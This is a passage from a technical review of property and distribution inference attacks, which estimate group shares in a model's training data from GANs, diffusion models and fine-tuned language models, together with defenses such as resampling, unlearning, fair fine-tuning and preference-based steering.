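The claim is plausible for rare groups, where the ratio depends on a few records. For a common group, the CelebA results suggest the opposite, because the leak shrank as the models overfitted. A direct test would keep the group ratio and the size of the training set fixed, vary the number of unusual records, and run both attacks on the same models.

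## Generative and language models

A generative model needs to learn how common each group is in its training data, because the images, texts or table rows it produces should resemble that data as a whole, whereas a model that estimates age from an X-ray doesn't need to learn how common girls' X-rays are. An observer can therefore estimate a group's share more directly by drawing samples from the generative model, labeling each one and reporting the share with the property. This doesn't require shadow models or access to the model's weights.

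### Sampling, labelling and counting

Suppose half of the training records describe women and the generator reproduces this share exactly. With 1,000 samples, the standard deviation of the observer's estimate is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or 1.6 percentage points, so about 95% of estimates fall within 3.1 points of the truth. With 20,000 samples, the standard deviation is 0.35 points.

More samples don't correct mistakes in labelling. If the labeller recognises a share t of the women and mistakes a share f of the men for women, the observer will count

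tα + f(1 − α)

A labeller that is right 80% of the time for both sexes turns a true share of 30% into 38%. An observer who knows t and f can solve for α.

A larger sample also doesn't help if the generator over-produces common types. A language model generates text by repeatedly drawing the next word, or piece of a word, from a list of probabilities. Many services sharpen these probabilities with a setting called temperature. A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales them to sum to one. Suppose the word that determines a patient's sex is "she" with probability 70% and "he" with probability 30%. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "he" falls to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.49), or about 16%, and the share of men would stay near 16% even in a million samples.

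GANs can have the same fault without any such setting. The generator learns to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones, and a narrow range of images may be enough for that. To correct the bias, the observer could train shadow generators on known ratios and measure the shares they produce, but this gives up the method's main advantage.

### Image and table generators

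Zhou and colleagues introduced the counting attack on GANs in 2021. For each task, they trained eight target models at each of five ratios (30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70%), 40 in total. They labelled 20,000 random outputs per model with a classifier and used the raw share of labels as the estimate. In a second version, the observer can choose the random numbers that the generator turns into an image. The researchers used 100 shadow GANs to find 100 inputs whose outputs best revealed the ratio. The table gives the average error in percentage points for three of their five tasks.

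| Training data and property | 20,000 random samples | 100 chosen inputs | Always answering 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, men | 2.4 | 9.8 | 12 |
| Asian faces, people aged 18 to 20 | 9.7 | 10.1 | 12 |
| Census, high incomes | 2.9 | 4.5 | 12 |

Counting worked well for sex and income, but the estimates of age were only slightly better than a blind guess. The age classifier was right about 80% of the time. If its mistakes were equally common in both age groups, they would account for an average error of 4.8 points, about half of the total. Choosing the inputs reduces the number of queries only slightly. With an unbiased generator and a perfect labeller, a count of 100 random samples would be off by about four points on average.

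In *PriSampler*, Hu and Pang (2023) applied the counting attack to diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image or a table row in many small steps. Tables are the easiest case because each generated row already includes the person's sex or age, so the attacker doesn't need to label it. Across 12 properties of census, bank and patient data, the average error was 0.5 percentage points and the largest was 1.7. In nine of the 12 cases, the model slightly over-produced the more common group. For example, smokers made up 8.8% of the patients but 7.8% of the generated rows. However, Hu and Pang tested each table only with its original group proportions, so the results don't show how the estimates would change with different proportions.

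The image experiments did vary the ratio, using 20 models trained on CelebA photographs with between 10% and 50% men. Estimates of the proportion of men were off by an average of 1.0 to 3.9 percentage points, depending on the type of model, and the worst estimate missed by 6.8. Always answering 30% would have been off by 12 points on average. One model trained on equal numbers of men and women produced 46.4% men, so balanced data doesn't guarantee balanced outputs. The estimates for one model became more accurate as its images became more realistic during training.

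These are small models by current standards, and similar tests on text-to-image models seem to be missing. The property-inference passage of a survey, *Responsible Diffusion* (2025), cites only Hu and Pang's study. Such models would be harder to attack by counting because they learn which images go with which captions. The share of women in the training images is

α = sum over captions c of Pr(c) · Pr(woman given c)

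An observer who requests 1,000 portraits of nurses learns about Pr(woman given c) for only one caption c. To recover α, they would also need to know how common each caption was in the training data.

### Medical dialogues

Language models raise a similar problem, since what they write depends on the prompt. *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?* used its PropInfer benchmark to test distribution inference on models fine-tuned on conversations between patients and doctors. GPT-4o labeled the patient's sex in 29,791 conversations, of which 15,000 were reserved for the target models and the rest for the observer. Each target model trained on 6,500 conversations, with 30%, 50% or 70% female patients.

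In the counting attack, the observer gives the model an opening such as "Hi, doctor, I have a medical question" and lets it continue. The researchers generated 2,000 texts from each of three such prompts and had GPT-4o label the patient's sex. They discarded unclear texts, calculated the share of women for each prompt and averaged the three shares.

The word-frequency attack requires shadow models, similar conversations and knowledge of how the developer fine-tuned the target:

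1. The observer fine-tunes five or six shadow models at each of seven ratios, from 20% to 80% women.
2. Each shadow model generates about 100,000 texts per prompt, and the observer records the share of texts that contain each word.
3. A selection procedure keeps the words whose frequency follows the ratio most closely.
4. A meta-classifier learns to predict the ratio from these frequencies, and the observer applies it to the target's texts.

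To take invented figures, if "pregnant" appeared in 2% of the texts generated by shadow models whose training data was 30% women, and in 4% when the data was 70% women, then a target model that used the word in 3% of its texts was probably trained on data with about 50% women. The actual meta-classifier combined up to several dozen words.

The researchers fine-tuned three open models in two ways. In one, the model learns to write the whole dialogue, as a tool that completes text for both patients and doctors would. In the other, it learns to write only the doctor's answers. The table gives the average error in estimating the share of women, in percentage points. Always answering 50% would give an error of 13.3 points.

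| Base model | Whole dialogue, counting | Whole dialogue, word frequency | Answers only, counting | Answers only, word frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 17.8 | 8.5 |
| Pythia | 3.8 | 4.4 | 26.8 | 13.1 |
| Llama 3 | 1.1 | 3.9 | 14.5 | 8.8 |

Counting works best for models trained on whole dialogues, but it is worse than a blind guess for models trained only on answers. Asking either kind of model directly for the share of female patients is about as bad as a blind guess, or worse.

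### Why it matters which part the model learns

Let x be the patient's message and y the doctor's answer. Training on the whole dialogue minimises

−log p(x) − log p(y given x)

and training on the answers drops the first term. The patient's sex usually shows in the message, so the share of women mostly affects p(x), which answer-only training never fits. This matches Hartmann and colleagues' result for classifiers whose inputs reveal the group.

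When the observer asks an answer-only model to write a patient's message, the result depends largely on what the model learned before fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, 64% of the patients Llama 1 wrote about were women. Judging from the errors, the shares were about 67%, 65% and 70% after answer-only training on data with 30%, 50% and 70% women. The estimate for the 70% dataset was nearly right only because the base model already wrote about women nearly that often.

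Word frequencies do better here because the shadow models share this bias, so the meta-classifier can learn how a small shift in the outputs corresponds to a large one in the data. The advantage may come from the shadow models rather than the words. An observer could also use shadow models to correct the simple count, but the table above doesn't include that combination. For whole dialogues, the count hardly needs correcting, and the researchers point out that a yes-or-no share is easier to estimate than the frequency of a rare word.

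The selected words fit this explanation. For Llama 1 trained on whole dialogues, they include "his", "her" and "female", whose frequencies correlate with the share of women at about 0.95 (negatively for "his"). With answer-only training, they include "ovaries" and "spotting", which correlate at about 0.8. For Llama 3, they include "squats", "cigarette" and "nifedipine", a blood-pressure drug.

Some of these words may reflect particular patients rather than men in general. If the researchers split the data at random, the observer had about 5,250 conversations with male patients, and each shadow set with 20% women used 5,200 of them. All the shadow models at that ratio would then have learned from nearly the same men.

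The word-frequency attack also had an easy test, because its seven training ratios included all three target ratios. Its estimates for the three Llama 1 models trained on whole dialogues with 50% women were exactly right. This suggests that the meta-classifier tends to output one of its training ratios, so its error could be larger at ratios it wasn't trained on, such as 35% or 45%.

The attack on answer-only models also depends on knowing the base model. With Llama 3 shadow models and a Llama 1 target, the error was about 20 points whether the training data was 30% or 70% women, which is no better than always guessing 50%. For whole dialogues, using the wrong base model made little difference.

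### Diagnoses

The researchers also estimated the share of patients with three kinds of concern, using models trained on 50,000 conversations. They tried only the counting attack because a fair word-frequency test would need extra data matched on each diagnosis. The errors for Llama 3, in percentage points, were:

| Concern | True share | Before fine-tuning | Answers only | Whole dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
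| Mental disorders | 5.1% | 3.5 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Digestive disorders | 12.7% | 4.6 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Childbirth | 10.6% | 10.3 | 7.7 | 4.6 |

Unlike sex, a diagnosis usually shows in the doctor's answer as well as the patient's message. This may be why training on answers alone also moved these estimates towards the truth. For childbirth, the estimate from whole dialogues was still only about 6%. The researchers suspect that safety training had discouraged the base model from writing about pregnancy. But safety training is unlikely to be the main cause, because Llama 1 and Pythia, which had not even been trained to follow instructions, wrote about childbirth almost as rarely before fine-tuning.

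All these target models were trained on data with the same shares of the three concerns, so it is hard to tell a recovered share from a lucky guess. Pythia's estimate for mental disorders was off by 1.8 points before training on any of the dialogues and by 1.8 or 1.9 points afterwards. When prompted directly about digestive disorders, Llama 1 was off by 0.2 points. But all three copies gave the same figure, probably a stock answer, and they were off by 9.2 points when prompted about childbirth.

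A follow-up by the same team, *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks*, mainly covers a defense but also tests the attacks on undefended models. The errors in estimating the share of women with Llama 1 were similar to the earlier ones. The second test used Qwen 2.5 and a set of medical calculations, of which 3%, 5% or 7% involved a certain formula for kidney function. When the model was trained on whole texts, the counting attack was off by 1.0 percentage points and the word-frequency attack by 0.9, only slightly better than the 1.3 from always answering 5%. When it was trained only on the answers, the counting attack was off by 21 points.

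### What went into pretraining

Fine-tuning data is only a small part of a language model's training data. Most of it is vast collections of pretraining text, whose make-up developers rarely disclose. Outsiders can't train shadow models at that scale, so researchers have turned to by-products of training and to text the models generate.

In 2024, Hayase and colleagues used tokenizers' public merge lists to estimate the makeup of the text the tokenizers were trained on. They put the share of text in languages other than English at 39% for GPT-4o's tokenizer and 47% for Mistral Nemo's, and the share of computer code at about 60% for the tokenizers of GPT-3.5 and Claude. The text used to train the models themselves may differ.

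One way to estimate a language model's training mix is to generate texts from it and count how many are of each type. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) did this for a range of models, generating 5,000 to 10,000 texts from each with only the start-of-text marker as a prompt. Across models, the share of web text in the output had a correlation of 0.92 with the true share in the pretraining data. Models trained on more web text therefore tended to write more of it, but the estimated shares could still be wrong, since halving every estimate would leave the correlation unchanged. Another approach, Data Proportion Detection, combines a count with formulas for how a model's error on each kind of text depends on the mix, according to the survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026).

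Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *LLMSurgeon*, correct the count for labelling errors. Suppose a classifier labels 90% of web pages and 20% of book passages as "web", and 76% of a model's texts receive that label. If w is the true share of web text, then

0.9w + 0.2(1 − w) = 0.76

so w is 80%. With more categories, the observer solves a system of such equations. The correction assumes that web pages written by the model look like real ones to the classifier.

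Luo and colleagues tested this on models with published training mixes, using six categories such as web pages, code and books. They scored each estimate by its overlap with the true mix, where 100% is a perfect match. The estimate for LLaMA 1, released in 2023, scored about 95%, but a guess can also score highly because web text dominates all of these mixes. The table compares the method with a guess that copies LLaMA 1's published mix without querying the model.

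| Model | Overlap, LLMSurgeon | Overlap, copying LLaMA 1's mix |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 94.5% | 90.7% |
| OLMo-2 | 89.2% | 86.1% |
| OLMo-3 | 86.4% | 89.2% |
| Amber | 78.9% | 81.2% |

Each does best twice, and their averages are almost equal. Luo and colleagues instead compare their method with adapted membership-inference attacks, several of which scored about 35% on LLaMA 1, the same as assigning equal shares to all six categories would score.

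The result also depends on the prompt. Neutral prompts gave the 94.5% for OLMo-1B, but prompts that asked for explanatory writing gave 23%. For Amber, the explanatory prompts gave 92%, a better result than the neutral prompts gave. An observer who doesn't know the true mix can't tell which kind of prompt gives the better result.

Similar sources are hard to separate. When Luo and colleagues treated C4, a filtered part of the Common Crawl web archive, as its own category, the overlap for the smaller LLaMA 1 model fell from 95% to 42%. For StarCoder, a model trained on 87 programming languages, the overlap was 30%. The method estimated that none of the code was Java and 27% was Python. Java actually had the largest share, at 13%, and Python made up 9%.

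Their most informative tests used versions of GPT-2 that they had trained themselves on different mixes. For a mix of mostly web text, the overlap was 88%, compared with 65% for guessing the balanced mix used to train another version. For a mix with 70% books, it was 50%, no better than the same guess. In another experiment, they replaced 5%, 10% or 20% of the training text with toxic writing, and the method estimated 7.9%, 12.0% and 22.7%. The method can therefore detect a change in the mix, at least when the added text is distinctive.

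Luo and colleagues acknowledge that training a model to follow instructions or human preferences may shift its outputs away from the pretraining mix. Most people use models trained this way, so counting a model's outputs may reveal little about its pretraining data.

### What is known about the weights

Nearly all of this evidence comes from model outputs. It also applies to models with public weights, where the observer can choose the temperature too. When counting outputs fails, as it does after answer-only training, a better attack could still recover the ratio from the weights.

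Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *WARP*, used the weights more directly. They fine-tuned two older and much smaller language models, BERT and GPT-2, on four text collections, each with three to ten classes, such as news topics or star ratings. The observer has the weights from before and after fine-tuning, plus labelled examples of each class, and must estimate each class's share of the fine-tuning data.

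For each example, the observer calculates the direction training on it would push the weights, then measures how well this matches the direction the weights actually moved. If a model's two weights moved from (0, 0) to (4, 3), they moved in the direction (0.8, 0.6). If sports articles push the weights in the direction (1, 0) and business articles in the direction (0, 1), their scores are 0.8 and 0.6, which suggests that sports articles contributed more. Huang and colleagues repeated the measurement at 15 points on the straight line between the old and new weights. A small network, trained on 32 models with known mixes, then converted the average scores into shares.

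The average error per class was 4.6 percentage points for BERT and 10.4 for GPT-2, compared with 15.4 for a guess of equal shares. A simpler method measured only how much fine-tuning improved predictions on each example, so it needed the model's outputs but not its weights. Its errors were 6.3 points for BERT and 14.1 for GPT-2, although Huang and colleagues gave it an unrealistic advantage by choosing the cut-off that worked best. Using the weights helped, but most of what the attack recovered from BERT could also be recovered from its outputs. If the models were trained to predict these same classes, the property being inferred was the label balance, which is closely tied to the task.

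*Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models* (Wolanowsky, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026) predicts the pretraining mix from the weights alone. Transformers have the same ordering problem as simpler networks, and they also contain pairs of matrices that can change together without affecting the output, as in LoRA adapters. The researchers represent each model as a graph designed so that such changes don't affect the prediction. This reduced the error in the predicted mix, measured by KL divergence, by 25% compared with earlier graph-based methods.

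The researchers tested their method on language models they had trained for the purpose, and they describe the task as a small-scale stand-in for auditing real models. The method learns from many models whose training data mixes are known. But only a few developers of large language models have published such mixes, and their models differ in much besides their data.

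## Protections and what they cost

A hospital that wants to share a bone-age model without revealing what proportion of its training X-rays came from girls can change the X-rays it trains on, the training procedure, or the finished model. Changing the data is the simplest option and has worked best in tests.

### Resampling the training data

Suppose 70% of the hospital's 10,000 X-rays are of girls. With under-sampling, the hospital trains its model on all 3,000 boys' X-rays and a random 3,000 of the girls'. With over-sampling, it repeats boys' X-rays until it has 7,000 for each sex. Both methods give the model a balanced training set, so resampling works against all three sources of leakage: different outcomes, misfit and finite data.

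Suri and colleagues tested resampling and label flipping (explained below). The table gives the models' accuracy at their own task and the KL test's average accuracy in distinguishing a ratio of 50% from ten other ratios. A single record would be enough for 65% accuracy in distinguishing the ratios.

| Protection | Census: task | Census: attack on sex | X-rays: task | X-rays: attack on age | CelebA: task | CelebA: attack on sex |
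|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.9% | 82.5% | 65.8% | 99.8% | 91.6% | 85.3% |
| Under-sampling | 77.5% | 56.7% | 65.4% | 59.1% | 90.8% | 53.7% |
| Over-sampling | 77.3% | 51.9% | 64.6% | 60.2% | 90.6% | 53.8% |
| 20% of labels flipped | 77.3% | 78.9% | 64.3% | 95.7% | 90.0% | 78.3% |
| 40% of labels flipped | 74.9% | 70.0% | | | | |

Resampling reduced every average leak to less than one record would reveal, and it lowered task accuracy by 0.4 to 1.2 percentage points. On the X-ray data, the leak was larger than average at some ratios. With under-sampling, the attack still distinguished a 50% ratio from a 20% ratio with 73.4% accuracy, which would otherwise require seeing about four records. On CelebA, Suri and colleagues also tried adding altered copies of photographs instead of exact duplicates. The models lost no task accuracy, but the attack's accuracy averaged 61.0%.

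Balancing a training set on one attribute can reduce a model's performance more for some groups than for others. When Suri and colleagues balanced the sexes in the census data, precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct) fell by up to 2% for non-white people and up to 1% for white people. On the X-rays, precision rose for some groups and fell for others, by as much as 20%. The effect on CelebA was negligible.

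The observer in the table used ordinary shadow models. An observer who under-sampled their own data in the same way did much better on the census data, averaging 80.4% accuracy, almost as high as with no protection. Average accuracy rose to 64.7% on CelebA but fell to 50.0% on the X-rays. Suri and colleagues report no such test for over-sampling.

The size of the training set probably explains the census result. A hospital that balances the sexes keeps 6,000 of its 10,000 X-rays if 70% are of girls, but only 2,000 if 90% are. If it picks at random within each sex, size is the only feature of the balanced set that still depends on the original ratio. An observer who knows how much data the hospital started with could infer that ratio from the balanced set's size.

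The hospital can prevent this by fixing the numbers in advance, for example at 1,000 girls and 1,000 boys. The training set then has the same distribution whether the hospital started with 10% girls or 90%, so even an attacker who has the weights and fully knows the method can't tell which it was. This assumes that the girls are alike in both cases, and that the boys are too. The method leaves 8,000 X-rays unused, and a hospital with fewer than 1,000 boys can't use it at these numbers.

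Over-sampling uses all the data but repeats some records during training. Suri and colleagues warn that this could change the model's accuracy on each group in a way an observer could learn to recognise. Repeated records are probably also easier to detect with a membership test.

### Hiding or blurring the records

Removing a sensitive column, such as sex, from the training data can increase leakage. Without it, the model may have to average over women and men, and that average reveals their ratio in the training set.

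On census data, Stock and colleagues tested removal, k-anonymisation (making values coarser until each record matches several others) and training on artificial records. These cut the attack's accuracy from 91.5% to between 61.5% and 63.5%, and lowered task accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. On photographs of faces, random noise cut the attack's accuracy from 86.5% to 52% but lowered task accuracy by 13 points. Adding scattered black and white pixels cut the attack's accuracy almost as much, to 53%, and lowered task accuracy by 4.4 points.

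These results probably overstate the protection because the observer didn't apply the same changes to the shadow models' data. Stock and colleagues expect that doing so would weaken the defence. Artificial data is an especially doubtful protection because generators trained on tables reproduce group shares to within about half a percentage point. Artificial records should therefore keep the original ratio unless the owner deliberately changes it.

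Label flipping gives some training records the wrong answer at random. In the earlier X-ray example, the model predicts 0.3 + 0.4α, where α is the share of boys. Flipping 20% of the labels changes this to

0.6 × (0.3 + 0.4α) + 0.2 = 0.38 + 0.24α

With this defence, the prediction still depends on the ratio α, but less steeply, so the same error in reading the prediction leads to an error in the estimate of α 1.7 times as large as without the defence. An observer who knows the flipping rate can still estimate α using the new formula.

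Suri and colleagues found that flipping 40% of the census labels still left the attack at 70.0%, and that flipping labels on CelebA left the classifier little better than guessing. They describe no test with shadow models trained on flipped labels, so part of the apparent protection may come from a mismatch between the shadow models and the target model, which had also made differential privacy look protective.

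### Adversarial training

Adversarial training makes a model robust to small changes in its inputs. At each step, the training program alters every photograph in the way that most increases the model's error, within a set limit, and trains the model on the altered photographs. Suri and colleagues expected this to reduce the leak by making the model less likely to learn patterns unrelated to its task.

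At moderate strength it had the opposite effect. The limit in the table is the largest change allowed to any pixel, on a scale from 0 to 255.

| Limit | Smile detection accuracy | Attack on share of women | Attack on age mix of sex classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.6% | 85.3% | 86.3% |
| 4 | 90.4% | 86.8% | 90.0% |
| 8 | 88.5% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
| 16 | 75.7% | 58.9% | 83.6% |

Suri and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that robust models rely more on features with a real connection to the task, including sex and age. At the highest strength, the leak of the sex mix shrank, but the smile detectors lost 16 points of accuracy. Label flipping, by contrast, reduced the leak at every strength they tried, so disturbing the training data doesn't affect leakage in one predictable way.

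### Learning only from causes

Hartmann and colleagues propose causal learning as a protection against leaks through different outcomes. A model that distinguishes cows from camels by the grass or sand behind them relies on a relation that holds in only some collections of photographs. A camel's hump is a more dependable sign. If a model uses only relations that hold in every collection, its predictions can't reveal which one it was trained on.

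Invariant risk minimisation requires data from several sources, such as different hospitals. It searches for a summary of the inputs for which the same prediction rule is best at every source. The model should therefore learn to ignore relations that vary between hospitals.

They tested the method on the artificial four-party data described earlier, in which one input caused the label and a second was a noisy copy of it. Networks given only the causal input leaked much less than ordinary ones about whether the fourth party had taken part. Networks trained with invariant risk minimisation had to learn which input to ignore, but were almost as well protected against an observer with the weights. Their protection was weaker against an observer with only query access, but still much better than that of ordinary networks.

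For a linear model on all four parties' data, the mean squared error is 0.67 with both inputs and 1 with only the causal input, an increase of half. If the second input's relation to the label reverses, the model that uses both inputs has an error of 2.44, while the causal model's error stays at 1. Causal learning can therefore improve accuracy when a model will meet unfamiliar data, but otherwise the added privacy comes with lower accuracy.

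Restricting a model to the causes of its label may not suit the bone-age model. Age causes bones to mature, not the reverse, so the restricted model couldn't use the X-ray. Looking for a stable relation between bones and age wouldn't help either, because that relation varies with each hospital's sex mix. Hartmann and colleagues tested the method on one artificial case, which concerned whether a party had participated rather than a group ratio.

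They recommend correcting misfit by using a model of a better form. For small training sets, they recommend collecting more data, but this should come last, because a model that fits better leaks more through differences in outcomes between groups.

### Unlearning the property

The owner of a finished model can attack it and then adjust the weights until the attack fails. Stock and colleagues call this property unlearning:

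1. The owner trains shadow models for each candidate property and a meta-classifier that reads their weights.
2. The owner applies the meta-classifier to the finished model. It might answer "50% women" with 92% confidence.
3. The owner calculates how each weight affects that answer and moves all the weights slightly towards a confidence of 50%.
4. If a step makes the meta-classifier more certain, the owner undoes it and tries one half the size.

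This usually took between two and 20 rounds and worked against the meta-classifier in question. On average, the models lost 0.2 points of accuracy on census data, 0.6 on handwritten digits and 0.8 on faces. Most of the computing time goes into training the 4,000 shadow models. At the reported speeds, training them one after another would take about nine hours for the small networks and two weeks for the face classifiers.

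A different meta-classifier could still recover the property. Stock and colleagues took 200 digit classifiers through 15 rounds of unlearning, each against a new meta-classifier, and then tested them with five others. They repeated this with four different splits of their 20 meta-classifiers. Some meta-classifiers were still right about almost every model and others were now confidently wrong, even though the average answer was near 50%, as it would be if the defense had worked. A meta-classifier that is reliably wrong also reveals the property to anyone who knows it is wrong.

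Unlearning a property against one meta-classifier doesn't protect against others, because they may rely on different weights. Suppose a higher share of women raises two of a model's weights, and one meta-classifier reads the first weight while another reads the second. Lowering the first weight defeats only the first meta-classifier. This fits the earlier finding that meta-classifiers trained for the same purpose relied on different parts of a model. Stock and colleagues also applied t-SNE, a method for drawing high-dimensional data on a flat map, to the weights without labelling the models by property. A model's distance from the centre of the map identified its property 86.7% of the time for digits and 72.0% for faces, but the map showed no such separation for census models.

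Unlearning is also meant to protect only against observers who can read the model's weights. It tries to preserve the model's predictions, so it is not designed to stop the KL test, which uses those predictions. Rescaling the neurons, as Ganju and colleagues suggested, has the same limitation.

Yang and colleagues criticise such methods for assuming that the attacker never adapts. In their defence, the owner repeatedly simulates an attack tailored to the current model and retrains the model to resist it. They report better protection than earlier defences, with less loss of accuracy and less computation. The method accounts for an attacker who adapts, but the model is trained to resist only the kinds of attack that its owner thought to simulate.

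### Fair fine-tuning

*Fair Finetuning Mitigates Distribution Inference Attacks* proposes a protection based on equalized odds, a fairness standard that requires a model to make each kind of error equally often for both groups. If a model that predicts whether people have high incomes was trained on men's records, its owner trains it further on women's records, mixed with some of the original ones. This training penalises the larger of two gaps between women and men: the gap in how often the model answers "high income" for people with high incomes, and the same gap for people without.

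The paper argues that the observer's advantage is then at most

Δ · W

where W measures how much the group shares differ between the two candidate populations. W is 1 when one population is all men and the other all women, and 0.8 when they are 90% and 10% men. As the X-ray example showed, this isn't a limit on every observer.

The experiments measure the accuracy gap that the loss test uses, such as the difference between a model's accuracy on men and on women. On census data, the method reduced this gap from 14.3 to 2.5 percentage points for sex and from 15.3 to 3.7 for race. Accuracy on the group the model first learned from fell from 79.6% to 75.7% in the sex experiment and from 79.7% to 71.1% in the race experiment. On a dataset about criminal reoffending, the gap was already small and rose from 2.0 to 3.4 points.

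Variations on the census experiment for sex show what does the work.

| Further training | Accuracy gap | Δ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.3 | 78.0 |
| Women's records only, standard penalty | 23.0 | 64.5 |
| Both sexes' records, no penalty | 4.2 | 20.6 |
| Both sexes' records, standard penalty | 2.5 | 4.3 |
| Both sexes' records, five times the penalty | 10.8 | 1.3 |

The paper attributes the protection to the fairness penalty, but adding the missing group's data already removed 10.1 of the 11.8 points. In the last row, the accuracy gap is far above Δ, but the proof covers only rates of positive answers. Accuracy can differ between groups simply because high incomes are more common in one of them.

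The test was also easy for the defender. When the original training data contained between 50% and 90% men, the gap was at most 1.6 points before any protection, so the loss test had almost nothing to detect in those models. Yet the KL test infers such ratios well from other census models. The paper didn't try any attack that uses shadow models, so it doesn't show whether fair fine-tuning hides a ratio from a capable observer.

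### Steering what a model generates

Resampling requires retraining, which is expensive for a language model already in use. *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks* instead proposes training the finished model a little more so that the texts it generates show a ratio the owner chooses, such as 50% women.

This defense adapts two existing methods. In direct preference optimization (DPO), the owner has the model write about patients and labels each text by the patient's sex. If too few texts are about women, the owner builds pairs that mark the text about a woman as preferred. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes a new batch at each step and receives a reward for each text about the sex under-represented in that batch. Training stops when the share of texts about women is within three percentage points of the target.

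The next table shows the average error, in percentage points, when estimating the share of women among the patients in the fine-tuning data. The models are copies of Llama 1 trained on whole dialogues, with true shares of 30%, 50% and 70%. Always guessing 50% would give an average error of 13.3 points.

| Protection | Counting attack | Word-frequency attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| Under-sampling before fine-tuning | 13.9 | 13.4 |
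| Changed temperature | 9.2 | 28.9 |
| DPO | 17.4 | 6.9 |
| GRPO | 13.6 | 8.2 |

Both methods defeat simple counting, but the word-frequency attack kept between half and two thirds of its advantage over a blind guess. Its shadow models were trained without either protection, and an observer who gave the shadow models the same extra training might do better. Under-sampling removed the advantage of both attacks.

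The DPO result also has a flaw that the average error does not show. The share of women in these models' texts was within 4.3 points of 50% on average, yet the counting attack missed the true share by 17.4 points, four more than a blind guess. Both figures can hold only if the models overcorrected, with nearly every deviation from 50% on the opposite side from the true share. An observer who knew about the defence could therefore conclude that a model whose texts featured 54% women had probably been trained mostly on men.

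The protection is weaker on prompts that the owner didn't use in the extra training. On four such prompts, the counting attack's error was 4.2 points without protection, 7.6 with GRPO and 11.7 with DPO.

The extra training takes little compute. DPO needs under half an hour on two graphics processors, and GRPO needs two to five hours, typically on four. On a set of medical calculations, the extra training lowered accuracy from 37.4% to about 37%, while under-sampling lowered it to 34.9%. The quality scores for the patient dialogues are little help in judging how much the protections hurt performance, because the model scored slightly higher before fine-tuning than after it.

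Hu and Pang's PriSampler protects diffusion models by changing how the owner draws samples, without changing the trained model. It brings a property of the generated images, such as the share of men, close to a value the owner has picked. This can protect images that the owner generates and publishes, but anyone who has the weights can use an ordinary sampler instead.

Steering has a drawback that accuracy scores don't measure. People often want a generator because its output resembles the original data. If a hospital hides its true share of smokers by publishing artificial patient records with a false share, it misinforms the researchers who use those records.

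### Formal guarantees

Differential privacy hides single records. The Pufferfish framework, which Kifer and Machanavajjhala published in 2012, lets the owner name other secrets. For every listed pair of secrets s and s′, and every data distribution the owner considers plausible, it requires that

Pr(result given s) ≤ e^ε · Pr(result given s′)

In attribute privacy, introduced earlier, the secrets are facts about a whole dataset or its distribution, such as whether it is 50% or 60% women. Distribution privacy directly limits how well an observer can tell two candidate distributions apart. With ε = 1, an observer could pick the correct one of two equally likely candidates at most 73% of the time.

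For a published statistic, the owner can calculate how much noise this takes. Suppose a hospital publishes the average blood pressure of 3,200 patients, and the average is 120 for women and 126 for men. Raising the share of women from 50% to 60% lowers the overall average by 0.6. If the share has no other effect on the average, adding noise from a Laplace distribution with a scale of 0.6 gives the guarantee for ε = 1. If readings are limited to between 60 and 200, replacing one patient changes the average by at most 0.044, so differential privacy needs about a fourteenth of the noise for the same ε.

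A network has thousands of weights, and the ratio may affect each of them. Even ten averages like this one would each need ten times the noise. The owner would also need to know how far a change in the ratio can move all the weights together, and nobody has a useful formula for that. Suri and colleagues found no protection with a theoretical guarantee for trained models. They note that Chen and Ohrimenko's guaranteed protection, which is based on distribution privacy, covers only statistical queries.

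Drawing a fixed number of records from each group removes the original group ratio before training starts, so the owner doesn't need to know how training would have encoded it.

### When the ratio affects the right answer

Hartmann and colleagues point out that when the property changes the relation between inputs and labels, a perfect model leaks the most, and anything that hides the property makes the model less accurate for the population its training data came from.

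The X-ray example shows how large the loss can be. If 70% of a hospital's patients are boys, 58% of its children with the bones in question are over 11, but a model trained on a balanced set predicts 50%. This error adds (0.58 − 0.50)², or 0.0064, to an unavoidable mean squared error of 0.24, an increase of under 3%. With 90% boys, the increase would be about 11%. The loss often doesn't show up in accuracy, which changes only when the balanced model's prediction and that of a model trained on the hospital's actual mix fall on different sides of 50%. This may be why resampling appeared to do so little harm.

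Hiding a training set's group composition makes a model perform worse, but the loss can be small. A hospital could also keep an unaltered model for its own patients and share only one trained on data balanced across groups.

The conflict disappears if the model takes the child's sex as an input, because it can then predict 70% for a boy and 30% for a girl, which is right for any mix of patients. Adding this input isn't enough by itself, since the Texas hospital models had it and still leaked. But a hospital that also trains on fixed numbers of girls and boys hides the ratio without distorting the predictions. A clinic normally knows each child's sex already, so the only drawback is having to discard some X-rays.

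### The owner has to know what to hide

Almost all of these protections require the owner to specify beforehand which property to protect. Resampling needs a label for it on every record, unlearning needs shadow models for it, and steering needs a way to recognise it in generated text. Causal learning is the main exception, though it needs data from several sources.

Protecting more properties quickly increases the amount of data lost. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 records and five unrelated yes-or-no attributes, each true of 30% of the people. Balancing one attribute by under-sampling keeps 6,000 records. Giving all 32 combinations of the five attributes equal shares keeps about 780. Balancing each attribute separately discards fewer records, but an attacker may still be able to infer the share of a combination, such as women with diabetes.

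Developers can't balance a training set on an attribute they haven't recorded. A company that trains a detector on its own machines' logs may never have noted which machines had a security patch, and a developer of speech recognisers may not know its speakers' accents. An observer with their own labelled examples could still look for these properties in the trained model.

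## Whether a recovered ratio is a breach of privacy, a lost secret or an audit

Deciding what to hide also means deciding whom a leak would harm. If an outsider works out that 46% of the children in a hospital's training data were girls, that might harm the children, the hospital or no one.

Josep Domingo-Ferrer argues in *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* that the children have none. Written out in full, the argument has three premises:

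1. Privacy protects individuals, so a breach requires a particular person about whom the observer has learned something private.
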